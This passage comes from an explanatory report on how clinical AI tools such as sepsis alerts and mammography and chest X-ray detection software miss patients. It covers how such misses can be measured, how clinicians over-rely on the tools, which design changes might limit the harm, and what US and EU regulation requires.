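| 3,000 | 6.7 | 10 points |
| 6,000 | 13.3 | 5 points |

To estimate sensitivity to within 10 percentage points, the hospital would have to test a third of all its unflagged patients. The precision of the estimate depends more on the number of misses than on the total number of patients, as Cronin and Vickers showed by re-examining two studies. In a study of 435 women, a swab test for cervical cancer had a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single false negative would have lowered it to 70%. A study of heart scans in 14,273 people found 32 false negatives and a corrected sensitivity of 65%. The sensitivity would have been 68% with 25 false negatives and 62% with 40.

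Auditors can find more misses by testing a larger share of the patients who scored just below the threshold. Suppose 900 of the 9,000 unflagged patients have such scores, and 15 of the 20 misses are among them. If the auditors test 225 of these patients and 225 of the other 8,100, the margin of error falls from 31 points to about 23. It doesn't fall further because they test only one in 36 of the other patients, so each miss they find there counts as 36. In simulations, Tang and colleagues found that adjusting the sample by risk improved precision when the score predicted misses well, but made little difference when it didn't.

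### Follow-up and later diagnoses

Researchers can also wait to see who turns out to be ill. Breast screening studies such as the MASAI trial do this by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a negative screening and the next one due. To count the tool's own misses, researchers have to check what the software reported for each interval cancer and add the cancers that radiologists found without its help. The count is still imperfect because some interval cancers did not exist at screening, and some missed cancers grow so slowly that doctors find them only at the next screening or later.

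For other conditions, a hospital can link the tool's output to later diagnoses in medical records or disease registries. This costs much less than testing thousands of people and covers every patient. In the example, if 15 of the 20 missed patients eventually had a diagnosis on record, the estimated sensitivity would be 80 out of 95, or 84%, which is four points above the true value. An estimate from an audit of 450 patients could easily be off by 20 points by chance.

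The follow-up period has to suit the disease, because researchers will overlook patients diagnosed late if it is too short and count new illnesses as misses if it is too long. Relying on follow-up only for patients with negative results can also make a test look better than it is, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. It cites a study of lung scans for blood clots, in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test. The researchers relied on follow-up for the other 74, so they could have missed small clots that cleared on their own.

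Linkage can also undercount missed cases because clinicians rely on the tool. A diagnosis appears in the records only if somebody suspects the illness and investigates. If the absence of an alert makes doctors less suspicious, some missed patients will never get the diagnosis, and the tool will seem more sensitive than it is. Random audits avoid this problem as long as the auditors test the patients rather than just read their records.

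### Predictions that come too late

Some apparent detections come too late to be useful. Sepsis software scores patients repeatedly, and a patient's score may cross the alert threshold only after a doctor has ordered antibiotics. If researchers count that alert as a success, they overstate how often the tool could have helped.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the size of this effect for the Epic Sepsis Model. They analysed 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the model's highest score up to each of three cutoff times. The strictest cutoff excluded scores after the patient met the criteria for sepsis or after the first sign of treatment, whichever came first. Signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous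 fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

The AUROC in the table is the probability that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the criteria or the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

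About 2,200 septic patients count as detected with the loosest cutoff but as missed with the strictest. With the strictest cutoff, a flagged patient was no more likely to have sepsis than any other patient in the data, where 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis.

Kamran and colleagues suspect that the predictions of Epic's model reflect clinicians' own suspicions, since its inputs include antibiotic orders. But the model also has less information early in a stay, which could also lower its AUROC at earlier cutoffs. To separate these explanations, they built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no orders. Between the middle cutoff and the strictest, the simple model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the fall in Epic's AUROC may therefore come from the earlier cutoff itself,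 and the rest from the model's dependence on clinicians' orders.

The strictest cutoff may exclude useful alerts. The most common first sign of treatment was a lactate test, which a doctor can order without having recognized sepsis, so an alert shortly afterwards could still help. The model's useful sensitivity was probably between 20% and 38%. Researchers can avoid this dispute by deciding in advance when an alert becomes too late and counting any patient flagged after that point as a tool miss.

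### A reader study that can detect harm

Even a perfect count of a tool's misses doesn't show how clinicians respond to them. For medical images, a reader study can show this by having the same people judge the same cases with and without the tool. But most such studies would not detect harm from misses, because they include too few of them. Recruiting more readers does little to help, as the approximate variance of the tool's average effect on missed cancers shows:

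$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{CR}$$

Here $C$ is the number of cancers the tool missed and $R$ is the number of readers. The effect varies between cancers by $\sigma_c$ and between readers by $\sigma_r$, and $\sigma_e$ is the noise in single decisions. Suppose $\sigma_c$, $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_e$ are 30, 10 and 50 percentage points. With 14 missed cancers and ten readers, as in the 2026 mammography study, the margin of error would be about 19 points. Doubling the number of readers would reduce it only to 17, but doubling the number of missed cancers would reduce it to 14.

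Researchers also have to disguise the large number of tool misses, as Alberdi and colleagues did in 2004. One way is to spread the misses over several sessions, among many cases that the tool gets right.

Half the readers, chosen at random, should start with the tool and half without it. Suppose the tool lowers readers' sensitivity on the cases it misses by 20 points, and their sensitivity falls another 10 points in the second session, with or without the tool, because they have become more reluctant to recall women. Readers who start unaided will seem to lose 30 points with the tool, and those who start with it will seem to lose 10. The average is the correct 20 points. If everyone started unaided, as in the 2026 study, the estimate would be 30.

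Finally, researchers should report results separately for correctly marked cancers, cancers with no marks, cancers with marks only in the wrong place, and healthy cases with and without marks. The healthy cases help show whether the tool has merely made readers less willing to recall anyone. Researchers can also put the separate results into the formula in the previous section to estimate the tool's average effect in practice, where it may miss a smaller share of cancers than in the test set.

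### Recalled women and recognized cancers

A study that counts only recalled patients can miss the effect of prompts, because a reader may recall a woman with cancer after marking a harmless spot. In *CAD in mammography* (2008), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues went back to the paper forms from the British trial to see which spots readers had marked. They entered 2,889 reports on 59 cancer cases into a database, then focused on the 45 cases that at least one reader had failed to recall.

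| Decisions about the 45 cancers | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled, cancer identified | 1,242 | 1,254 |
| Recalled for something else | 196 | 196 |
| Not recalled | 704 | 692 |

The totals are almost the same, but many individual decisions changed. Of the 196 recalls for something other than the cancer, only 78 were the same reader's decision about the same woman in both readings. For the remaining 118, in the other reading the reader either identified the cancer or did not recall the woman.

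The 45 cases contained 82 separate signs of cancer, such as a mass or a cluster of calcium deposits. The tool had marked 48 of them correctly, and readers judged these suspicious 2.0 percentage points more often when they could see the prompts. For the other 34, which had no prompt or the wrong kind of prompt, the rate fell by 3.7 points. Across all 82 signs, the rate fell by 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant, although both separate effects were. Readers also judged a harmless spot suspicious 4.9 points more often when they could see a false prompt on it.

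The 3.7-point loss is much smaller than the losses of 25 and 32 points in the studies that deliberately included many tool misses. The study that found it had a stronger design in one respect, because the same readers judged every case both ways in random order. But the figures are not directly comparable, because some of the unmarked signs belonged to a cancer that the tool had marked elsewhere, so readers still had a prompt drawing their attention to the case. The analysis also relied on one expert to locate the cancers. Still, the result is a reason to suspect that a missing prompt typically does less harm than the most striking results suggest.

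Alberdi and colleagues also examined which readers the prompts helped. Regression to the mean could explain the best readers' losses in the 2013 analysis, so to reduce it they measured each reader's ability over both the aided and unaided readings instead of only the unaided one. Correct prompts helped the weaker readers most. The best 10% to 20% of readers still appeared more likely to dismiss some moderately difficult signs of cancer when the tool had marked them correctly. If that is right, tool misses can't be the only reason good readers sometimes do worse with a tool.

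### What trials add

Clinicians in a reader study know that their decisions won't affect a patient, and the study ends before their habits can change much. A trial can follow clinicians for months and measure delays, complications and deaths. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) recommends cluster-randomized trials, which give some clinicians access to a tool and withhold it from others. Clinicians in the control group then have no alerts to rely on, unlike clinicians whose patients are randomly split between live and silent alerts.

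To isolate the harm from misses, researchers also need to run the tool silently in the control group. They can then compare the patients it missed in one group with those it missed in the other. The German PRAIM study had such data for mammograms, although it was not randomized.

This comparison requires a very large trial. If 5% of patients have sepsis and the tool misses a fifth of them, it misses one patient in every 100. Suppose clinicians promptly recognize sepsis in 50% of these patients without the tool and 40% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about 385 such patients in each group, which means enrolling 38,500 patients per group. It would need still more because patients on the same ward tend to get similar care.

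Verification bias can affect trials as well. Flags lead to tests, so doctors may diagnose more disease in the group with the tool even if both groups are equally ill. Researchers can reduce this bias by auditing a random sample of patients in each group, or by comparing outcomes, such as death, that don't depend on whether a doctor suspected the disease.

### Alerts that stop without anyone noticing

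A tool that worked well in a trial can break later. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They estimated how many alerts were missing or extra by comparing the actual count with the count expected from normal periods. The same alert can appear several times for one patient, so fewer patients were affected than the number of missing or extra alerts.

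| Alert | Fault | Estimated effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | Missing for new users of the drug | 9,774 missing alerts | Over three years |
| Lead tests for two-year-olds | Missing entirely | 176,708 missing alerts | 850 days |
| Reminders across the system | False alarms after an upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days |
| Drugs to prevent clots in heart patients | False alarms for patients already taking one | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days |

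Users reported both sets of false alarms almost immediately. One false alarm recommended a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy. The failures that stopped alerts from appearing lasted much longer, and the researchers discovered those themselves.

The amiodarone alert failed because someone changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099 without updating the alert's rule, which still looked for the old code. Patients who already had the old code still triggered the alert, and new patients weren't due for a thyroid test for a year, so the number of alerts fell slowly. Wright found the fault by chance in February 2013, when the alert didn't appear for test patients during a demonstration. His team then plotted the daily totals for all 201 active alerts and saw that the alert for lead tests had once stopped for more than two years. Somebody had apparently added conditions about sex and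 smoking to its rule by mistake, so the rule could not be met.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 hospital executives responsible for medical software. Of these, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and six had found them by reviewing reports on the system's performance. The respondents were not a representative sample, but such problems also occur outside Boston. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases from a range of health care organizations, including both false alarms and missing alerts.

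Hospitals can detect when an alert suddenly stops firing by counting alerts each day. To detect a gradual failure like the amiodarone one, they also need to compare that count with the number of patients who should trigger the alert. They can also enter fictional patients into the live system after every software change and see whether the right alerts appear. These checks only show whether an alert works as designed. A sepsis rule that misses a fifth of septic patients would pass all of them, so hospitals still need audits or linkage to find misses caused by the rule itself.

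### Predictions that change what happens

Once clinicians act on a tool's predictions, its measured accuracy becomes harder to interpret. Suppose a tool flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 18 of the others would deteriorate, which gives a sensitivity of 69%. Staff treat the flagged patients and prevent half of their deteriorations, so 20 flagged patients and 18 others deteriorate. The measured sensitivity falls to 53%, although the tool misses no more patients than before and its flags helped staff prevent 20 deteriorations.

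If staff also checked unflagged patients less carefully, and ten more of them deteriorated as a result, measured sensitivity would fall to 42%. A fall in sensitivity can therefore result from successful treatment, harmful reliance or both.

van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a tool can also harm patients while its measured accuracy improves. They give the example of a hospital that used to offer radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. It introduces a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and now treats only patients whom the model expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

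Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When everyone got radiotherapy, 60% of the slow-growing group and 40% of the fast-growing group survived six months, and the model's accuracy, measured by AUROC, was 0.60. If the fast-growing group stops getting radiotherapy and its survival falls to 20%, the AUROC rises to 0.71. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would conclude that the model had improved.

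The same problem could arise in intensive care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that excludes some patients from a form of life support because it predicts that fewer than 10% would survive. Denying them the treatment could make the prediction come true, and if the treatment later improved enough to save them, the hospital wouldn't find out.

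van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple case, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, so the proofs don't show how often accurate tools cause harm. They do show that hospitals need to track treatments and outcomes as well as accuracy, especially for patients who get less care because of a prediction.

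### What reporting guidelines ask for

Current guidelines cover parts of this problem. Under STARD, the main guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy, researchers should report how many patients had the reference test, tabulate its results against the tool's, and explain how they handled missing results. Readers can use this information to spot verification bias. STARD-AI, an extension for AI, followed in 2025.

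CONSORT-AI, which covers randomized trials of AI, requires researchers to describe any analysis of the system's errors or explain why they did none. DECIDE-AI, which covers early studies in clinical use, requires them to report significant errors by the software and its users, and how often users agreed with the system. These requirements should reveal some misses. But neither guideline specifically requires researchers to compare clinicians' sensitivity among patients the tool missed with their sensitivity among similar patients seen without it. A study can therefore follow either guideline and still omit the comparison that would reveal harm from relying on the tool.

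## Tool design, working rules and regulation that limit the harm

The surest way to prevent harm from missed detections is to reduce their number. A company can do this by making its tool more accurate, and a hospital can sometimes do it by lowering the tool's threshold, though this causes more false alarms. Every tool will still miss some patients, so researchers have also tried to change how clinicians respond when it does. The experiments below all used medical images, and most had only a few readers, so their results may not apply to sepsis alerts or drug warnings. Even for breast imaging, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* cautions that direct evidence on some of the biases it discusses is limited.

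### A box around the suspicious area

In the 2023 chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, six radiologists judged the same 90 X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, deciding which patients needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw a label of "Normal" or "Abnormal" for each X-ray and believed it came from an AI system. The researchers had written the labels themselves and made 12 of them wrong, calling four patients with cancer normal and eight patients without it abnormal.

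| Session | Cancers missed when the label wrongly said "Normal" | Needless scans when the label wrongly said "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The wrong labels misled the radiologists in every session with AI. The researchers chose four cancers that were easy to find, because they wanted cases that radiologists would normally get right. A real tool would probably miss cancers that are harder to find. Radiologists would miss more of these without AI too, so the tool's wrong labels could turn fewer correct decisions into errors.

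The AI drew boxes only on X-rays it labelled "Abnormal". For the four cancers the AI missed, the radiologists therefore saw the word "Normal" and an unmarked X-ray whether or not the box feature was on. Yet they missed fewer of these cancers in the session with boxes (p = 0.04). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes save effort on flagged X-rays, which leaves radiologists more attention for the others. Boxes may instead expose the AI's mistakes, since a radiologist who sees one around a harmless spot may trust the next "Normal" less. If the first explanation is right, radiologists should spend less time on flagged X-rays and more on unflagged ones when they have boxes. If the second is right, the benefit should appear only after they have seen some boxes around harmless spots.

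The result may also be a fluke. The researchers excluded one radiologist who guessed part of the experiment's purpose. The other five made only 20 decisions per session about the missed cancers, so the fall from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to two or three decisions. The session with boxes also came last for everyone, after they had seen the same X-rays three times. Boxes did help the radiologists find more of the cancers that the AI correctly flagged, which is reason enough to use them, but the evidence that they protect against misses is weak.

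Radiologists recommended fewer needless scans when they believed the AI's result would be deleted (p = 0.03), though again the difference was only about two decisions in 40. They also missed fewer cancers, but that difference was not statistically significant. Bernstein and colleagues think radiologists are reluctant to contradict an AI when there will be a record of the disagreement. But a hospital that deleted the results could no longer count the tool's misses. It could store them for audits outside the patient's file, but the experiment didn't test whether radiologists would feel as free to disagree then.

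### Warnings that the tool makes mistakes

Kunar and Watson (2023) tested whether warnings reduce over-reliance in three experiments. Each had 40 participants, none trained to read mammograms. Participants learned to recognize a few masses and then searched mammograms for them, with red boxes as prompts. When a mass was present, the box was in the right place 60% of the time, in the wrong place 20% of the time, and absent 20% of the time.

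In the first experiment, a mild warning that the prompts could cause people to miss a cancer had no more effect than a statement that the prompts were helpful. In the second, the researchers told one group that the prompts were often incorrect and to ignore them, and told the other group to use them. The group told to ignore the prompts missed fewer cancers when the prompt was in the wrong place, and raised fewer false alarms when a healthy image had a prompt. It missed no more of the correctly marked cancers than the other group.

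The warning made no significant difference to the detection of cancers in images that had no box, the kind of tool miss that seemed to do the most harm in the 2004 mammography study. This makes sense, because people can only ignore a box and search elsewhere if the image has one.

In the third experiment, only a tenth of the images contained a cancer, instead of half. The strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer had a significant effect on misses. Because cancers were rarer, only 20 of the 695 images without a box contained one (2.9%), compared with 20 of 95 (21%) in the second experiment. Cancers are rarer still in a screening programme, so a warning might do little to reduce misses there.

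Kunar and Watson compared an instruction to ignore the prompts with an instruction to use them, but had no group with neutral instructions, so some of the difference could come from the encouragement rather than the warning. A hospital is unlikely to buy a tool and tell its staff to ignore it. If it did, staff might reject good advice too. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this tendency algorithmic aversion.

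A more specific warning might work better. If a hospital tells radiologists that its tool misses one cancer in five, mostly faint ones in dense tissue, they know where to look harder. Percentages alone may not be enough, since the radiologists in the 2022 study described earlier misjudged a woman's risk even when they could see the tool's sensitivity and false alarm rate. Publishing only the false omission rate could increase overreliance, because it makes misses sound rare.

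Dratsch, who led the experiment with wrong BI-RADS suggestions, has proposed showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reaches its outputs, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions, according to RSNA. These ideas are reasonable, but his experiment did not test them. Accountability could backfire if radiologists feel safer agreeing with the AI, as they may have in the chest X-ray experiment.

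### Findings that appear only on request

*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010) describes a system that hides its findings until the reader clicks on a spot. If the software has marked that spot, an outline appears, coloured to show the level of suspicion the software assigned. Otherwise nothing appears. Every image looks the same before the reader clicks, so readers can't take reassurance from seeing a whole image without prompts.

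Four radiologists and five other people with experience reading mammograms judged 120 cases with and without the system. Forty of the women had a cancer that screening had missed but that was visible in hindsight. The researchers measured the average share of cancers that readers located correctly while recalling no more than 10% of the healthy women.

| Readers | Without the system | With the system |
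|---|---|---|
| Four radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% |
| Five non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% |
| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% |

The improvement across all nine readers was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but most of it came from the non-radiologists, and one of the four radiologists did worse with the system. Radiologists took an average of 73 seconds per case with the system and 70 without it.

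The system also spared readers many false alarms, since on average they never clicked on about half of the software's 546 marks on healthy tissue. The comparison held false recalls to the same range, so the readers' additional cancer detections weren't simply the result of recalling more women.

The drawback is that a reader who overlooks a cancer gets no help from a correct mark on it. On average, the radiologists neither clicked on nor reported 6.5 of the 41 marks on cancers. The researchers accepted this because they believed readers more often misjudge a cancer they have seen than overlook one.

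The paper doesn't give separate results for the seven of the 40 cancers that the software missed, so it is harder to tell how the system affects those cases. When a reader clicks on one of these cancers, nothing appears. The reader may find that more persuasive than an unmarked image, because it is a response to the exact spot that looked suspicious. The system could therefore make readers search more carefully but also quicker to dismiss what they find.

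The researchers also tried replacing this judgment with a formula that averaged the reader's suspicion score for each spot with the software's, counting the software's score as zero if it had not marked the spot. This raised the radiologists' result to 32.7%, slightly better than they did using the system themselves. On average, then, being less suspicious of unmarked spots improved results, even though the formula lowered the score of every cancer that the software had missed.

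### Heatmaps that explain the advice

Some tools display a heatmap, a coloured layer that shows which parts of an image most influenced the AI's output. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, warns that such a map can make a wrong assessment more convincing, although his own experiment found the opposite.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study by Pesapane and colleagues. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, first unaided, then with an AI's suggested category, and then with both the suggestion and a heatmap. The researchers had shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category without telling the radiologists. The suggestion appeared before the radiologist's own decision in half of these cases and after it in the other half.

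| Wrong suggestion appeared | Radiologists misled, no heatmap | Radiologists misled, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before their decision | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| After their decision | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

A heatmap may help because it lets the radiologist see that the AI was reacting to something irrelevant. But the session with heatmaps always came last, as the session with boxes did in the chest X-ray experiment, so the radiologists had already seen the cases twice. They may have been less impressed by the AI the second time they used it, even without a heatmap. The raw figures also imply that the odds of being misled by a suggestion that came first fell by about 62%, but the estimated drop was only 44% after statistical adjustment.

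These figures combine suggestions that were too high with suggestions that were too low, so they don't show whether heatmaps reduce misses, false alarms or both. When the AI misses a cancer, its heatmap might highlight healthy tissue and draw the radiologist's attention away from the tumour. It might also reveal that the AI gave the tumour no weight. Separate results for cancers that the AI rated too low would help show which effect is more common.

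### Reading first and opening the AI output second

Pesapane describes reading the image before opening the AI output as the easiest available protection against adopting the AI's answer. A radiologist who has already searched the whole image can't cut the search short because the AI found nothing. The laboratory experiments described earlier also suggest that prompts do less harm when they appear after the viewer's first decision.

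The evidence from mammography is less encouraging about reading the images before seeing the tool's output. Alberdi and colleagues told readers in 2004 to examine the films before looking at the prompts, and those readers still found fewer of the unmarked cancers than readers without the tool. In Pesapane's experiment, wrong suggestions misled radiologists 33.9% of the time when shown after a first reading and 36.1% when shown before it. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups of cases were different, and the researchers counted revising a first impression as the error in the first group and following the AI as the error in the second. Still, the gap should have been larger if reading first offered strong protection.

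The rule's weakness is that readers can change their minds. A stricter version would let the AI add findings but never remove them, so a radiologist who suspected a cancer unaided would have to act on it or refer it to a colleague. Prompting systems traditionally worked this way, and *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* notes that readers were strongly discouraged from dropping a finding because the software had not marked it. If readers follow the stricter rule, a tool miss can't lead them to dismiss a cancer they have already found. A miss could still do harm if they search less carefully the first time because they expect the AI to catch what they overlook.

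The stricter rule, which stops readers from dropping a suspicion after seeing the AI's output, increases false alarms. In the 2026 eye-tracking study, readers recalled fewer healthy women when they had the AI, and the rule would undo some of that reduction. The AI's own false alarms could add more recalls.

Reading mammograms before seeing the tool's output also takes time. In the German screening study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 30 seconds on unclassified ones. If the tag accounted for all of that 14-second difference, hiding it until after the first reading would add about 220 hours for each of the two readers in a programme that screens 100,000 women and tags 57% of them as normal. The true figure is probably lower, because the tagged mammograms were easier.

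Some tools reveal their result before the radiologist opens the image. Triage software moves flagged scans to the top of the queue, so a radiologist can guess that it found nothing on a scan halfway down. Hospitals could hide the reason for the order, as one of the head scan studies did, though radiologists might work it out. A cap on waiting time limits the delay for patients whose findings the software missed, but it doesn't change what radiologists infer from the order.

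Sepsis alerts present a different problem because doctors do not assess a patient at a single moment. A hospital could ask staff to record whether they suspect infection when the patient arrives, before they see the score. This might have helped the 88-year-old man described earlier, whose doctors could have written "possible pneumonia" before learning that he had screened negative.

### Keeping a log of disagreements

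If radiologists record one decision before they see the AI output and another afterwards, a hospital can directly measure some of the harm during ordinary work. Among women later found to have cancer, it can count those whom the radiologist first suspected and then cleared. It can also count the healthy women who avoided a needless recall because of the AI.

Pesapane recommends a simpler log, with one line each time the radiologist overrules the AI or is overruled by it. He argues that after a year, this would show how the tool fails in that department. The log would include AI misses that the radiologist caught, but not cancers that both missed, because it records only disagreements. In the Australian sepsis study, such a log could at best have captured the alert's misses that clinicians caught, which were roughly half. To find the rest, a hospital needs to audit unflagged patients or later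 diagnoses.

A log could also discourage disagreement, if radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI when there is a record. The legal risk described earlier gives them another reason to worry. Keeping the log out of the patient's file and using it only to judge the tool might ease this concern, but local law determines whether doing so would protect radiologists in court.

### Who can change a threshold or switch a tool off

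A log or an audit helps patients only if somebody can act on the results. Sometimes the hospital can do this. The Stanford hospital chose its own threshold for deterioration alerts, and the Melbourne hospital switched its sepsis alert off. With other products, the company may set the threshold, so the hospital can only accept it, complain or stop using the tool.

Who sets the threshold matters, because a manager responding to staff complaints will usually raise it. This may be right, but whoever decides should also know how many more patients the tool would miss. Suppose that, for the tool in the example of 1,000 patients, a higher threshold would cut false alarms from 95 to 48 and raise misses from 10 to 15. At a threshold probability of 5%, five more misses are as bad as 95 false alarms, and the change would prevent only 47, so it would do more harm than good.

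Switching a tool off can also cause misses, because staff who are used to alerts may still be reassured when none appears until they learn that the tool has stopped. The Boston faults described earlier show how long that can take. Hospitals should therefore announce every shutdown. Ideally, the screen should also show when the software last checked the patient, so that clinicians can tell whether it found nothing or didn't check.

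None of these arrangements is expensive, but there is little evidence about which of them works. The Melbourne hospital could judge whether its alert was worth keeping only because its evaluation counted misses as well as false alarms.

### What US rules require

The FDA treats triage software for medical images as a class II device, the middle of its three risk classes. An FDA order (2020) requires this software to meet *special controls*, which are extra conditions for that type of device. A company usually gets a new product cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

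According to FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, which reproduces the regulation, the special controls require information including the algorithm's accuracy, with its statistical uncertainty, and separate results for factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment. A hospital should therefore be able to find out how often the software missed the condition in tests, and in which kinds of patient.

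The regulation also calls for evidence that triage works, such as a shorter time to review for prioritized images. It doesn't mention the longer wait for patients whom the software misses. The definition of the class, quoted by Innolitics, describes the software as operating in parallel with the standard of care, which remains the default for all cases. Images are still read as usual, but the wait changes if the hospital reorders its queue.

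After launch, US manufacturers have to report deaths and serious injuries to which their device may have contributed, and malfunctions that could cause them. The FDA lists triage software as ineligible for summary malfunction reporting, which lets companies report some malfunctions in batches. However, if a tool has a stated sensitivity of 90%, a single missed patient is not clear evidence of a malfunction. Companies also can't report a miss that nobody has noticed, and the regulation for this class of device does not require the company or the hospital to look for missed cases.

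Congress exempted some other decision-support software from the definition of a device in 2016, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley. To qualify, software must meet four criteria: it must not analyze images or signals, it must work from medical information, it must support a professional's decision without directing it, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

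The FDA explains how it applies these criteria in guidance that it revised on 6 January 2026 and corrected on 29 January. It says that automation bias can lead to omission errors as well as commission errors, and that the bias increases in urgent situations because people have too little time to consider other information. The FDA therefore doesn't accept that a clinician can independently review software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions. An alert for sepsis or stroke remains a device, while a notice about two interacting drugs can be exempt. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease, but it does intend to enforce them if the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

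Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the revision moved the condition about urgency from one criterion to another without changing the overall approach, and that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical.

The guidance cites only one 2004 conference paper for its claim that urgency increases automation bias, though the claim is plausible. Lyell and colleagues found no sign that busier conditions increased reliance, although their test was weak.

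A more serious problem is that independent review does little to prevent omission errors. A doctor can check why software recommended a drug, but has no recommendation to check when no alert appears. Students in the prescribing experiment missed the most errors when there was no alert, and warnings about interacting drugs, which can be exempt, may fail in the same way. The guidance does recommend that software report missing or corrupted data, which would help when a tool gives no alert because it lacks a test result. It also recommends a summary of validation results, which could show clinicians the miss rate.

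The guidance is non-binding and explains which software is a device, so it doesn't require anyone to count a tool's missed detections after launch. The reporting duties for devices also don't apply to software outside the definition.

### What EU rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The article also specifically requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. AI medical devices are high-risk if they need assessment by an outside body before sale, as most diagnostic software does.

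Awareness may not help much, since the mild warning in Kunar and Watson's first experiment had no effect and even the strong one didn't help with unmarked cancers. The power to override is also more useful against false alarms than misses, because a clinician has to suspect a miss before overriding it. Article 26 may matter more to hospitals. It requires organizations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital would therefore need to decide in advance who may act when a tool fails.

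These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. For uses the Act lists separately as high-risk, including systems for triaging emergency patients, the new date is 2 December 2027.

The AI Act comes closer than the US rules to requiring companies to count misses. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyze data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life, and the EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires similar monitoring from device makers. But neither law specifically requires anyone to test a sample of unflagged patients. If a company gathered data only from hospitals that investigate only flagged patients, its estimate of sensitivity would have the same verification bias as the hospitals' own estimates, even after years of monitoring.
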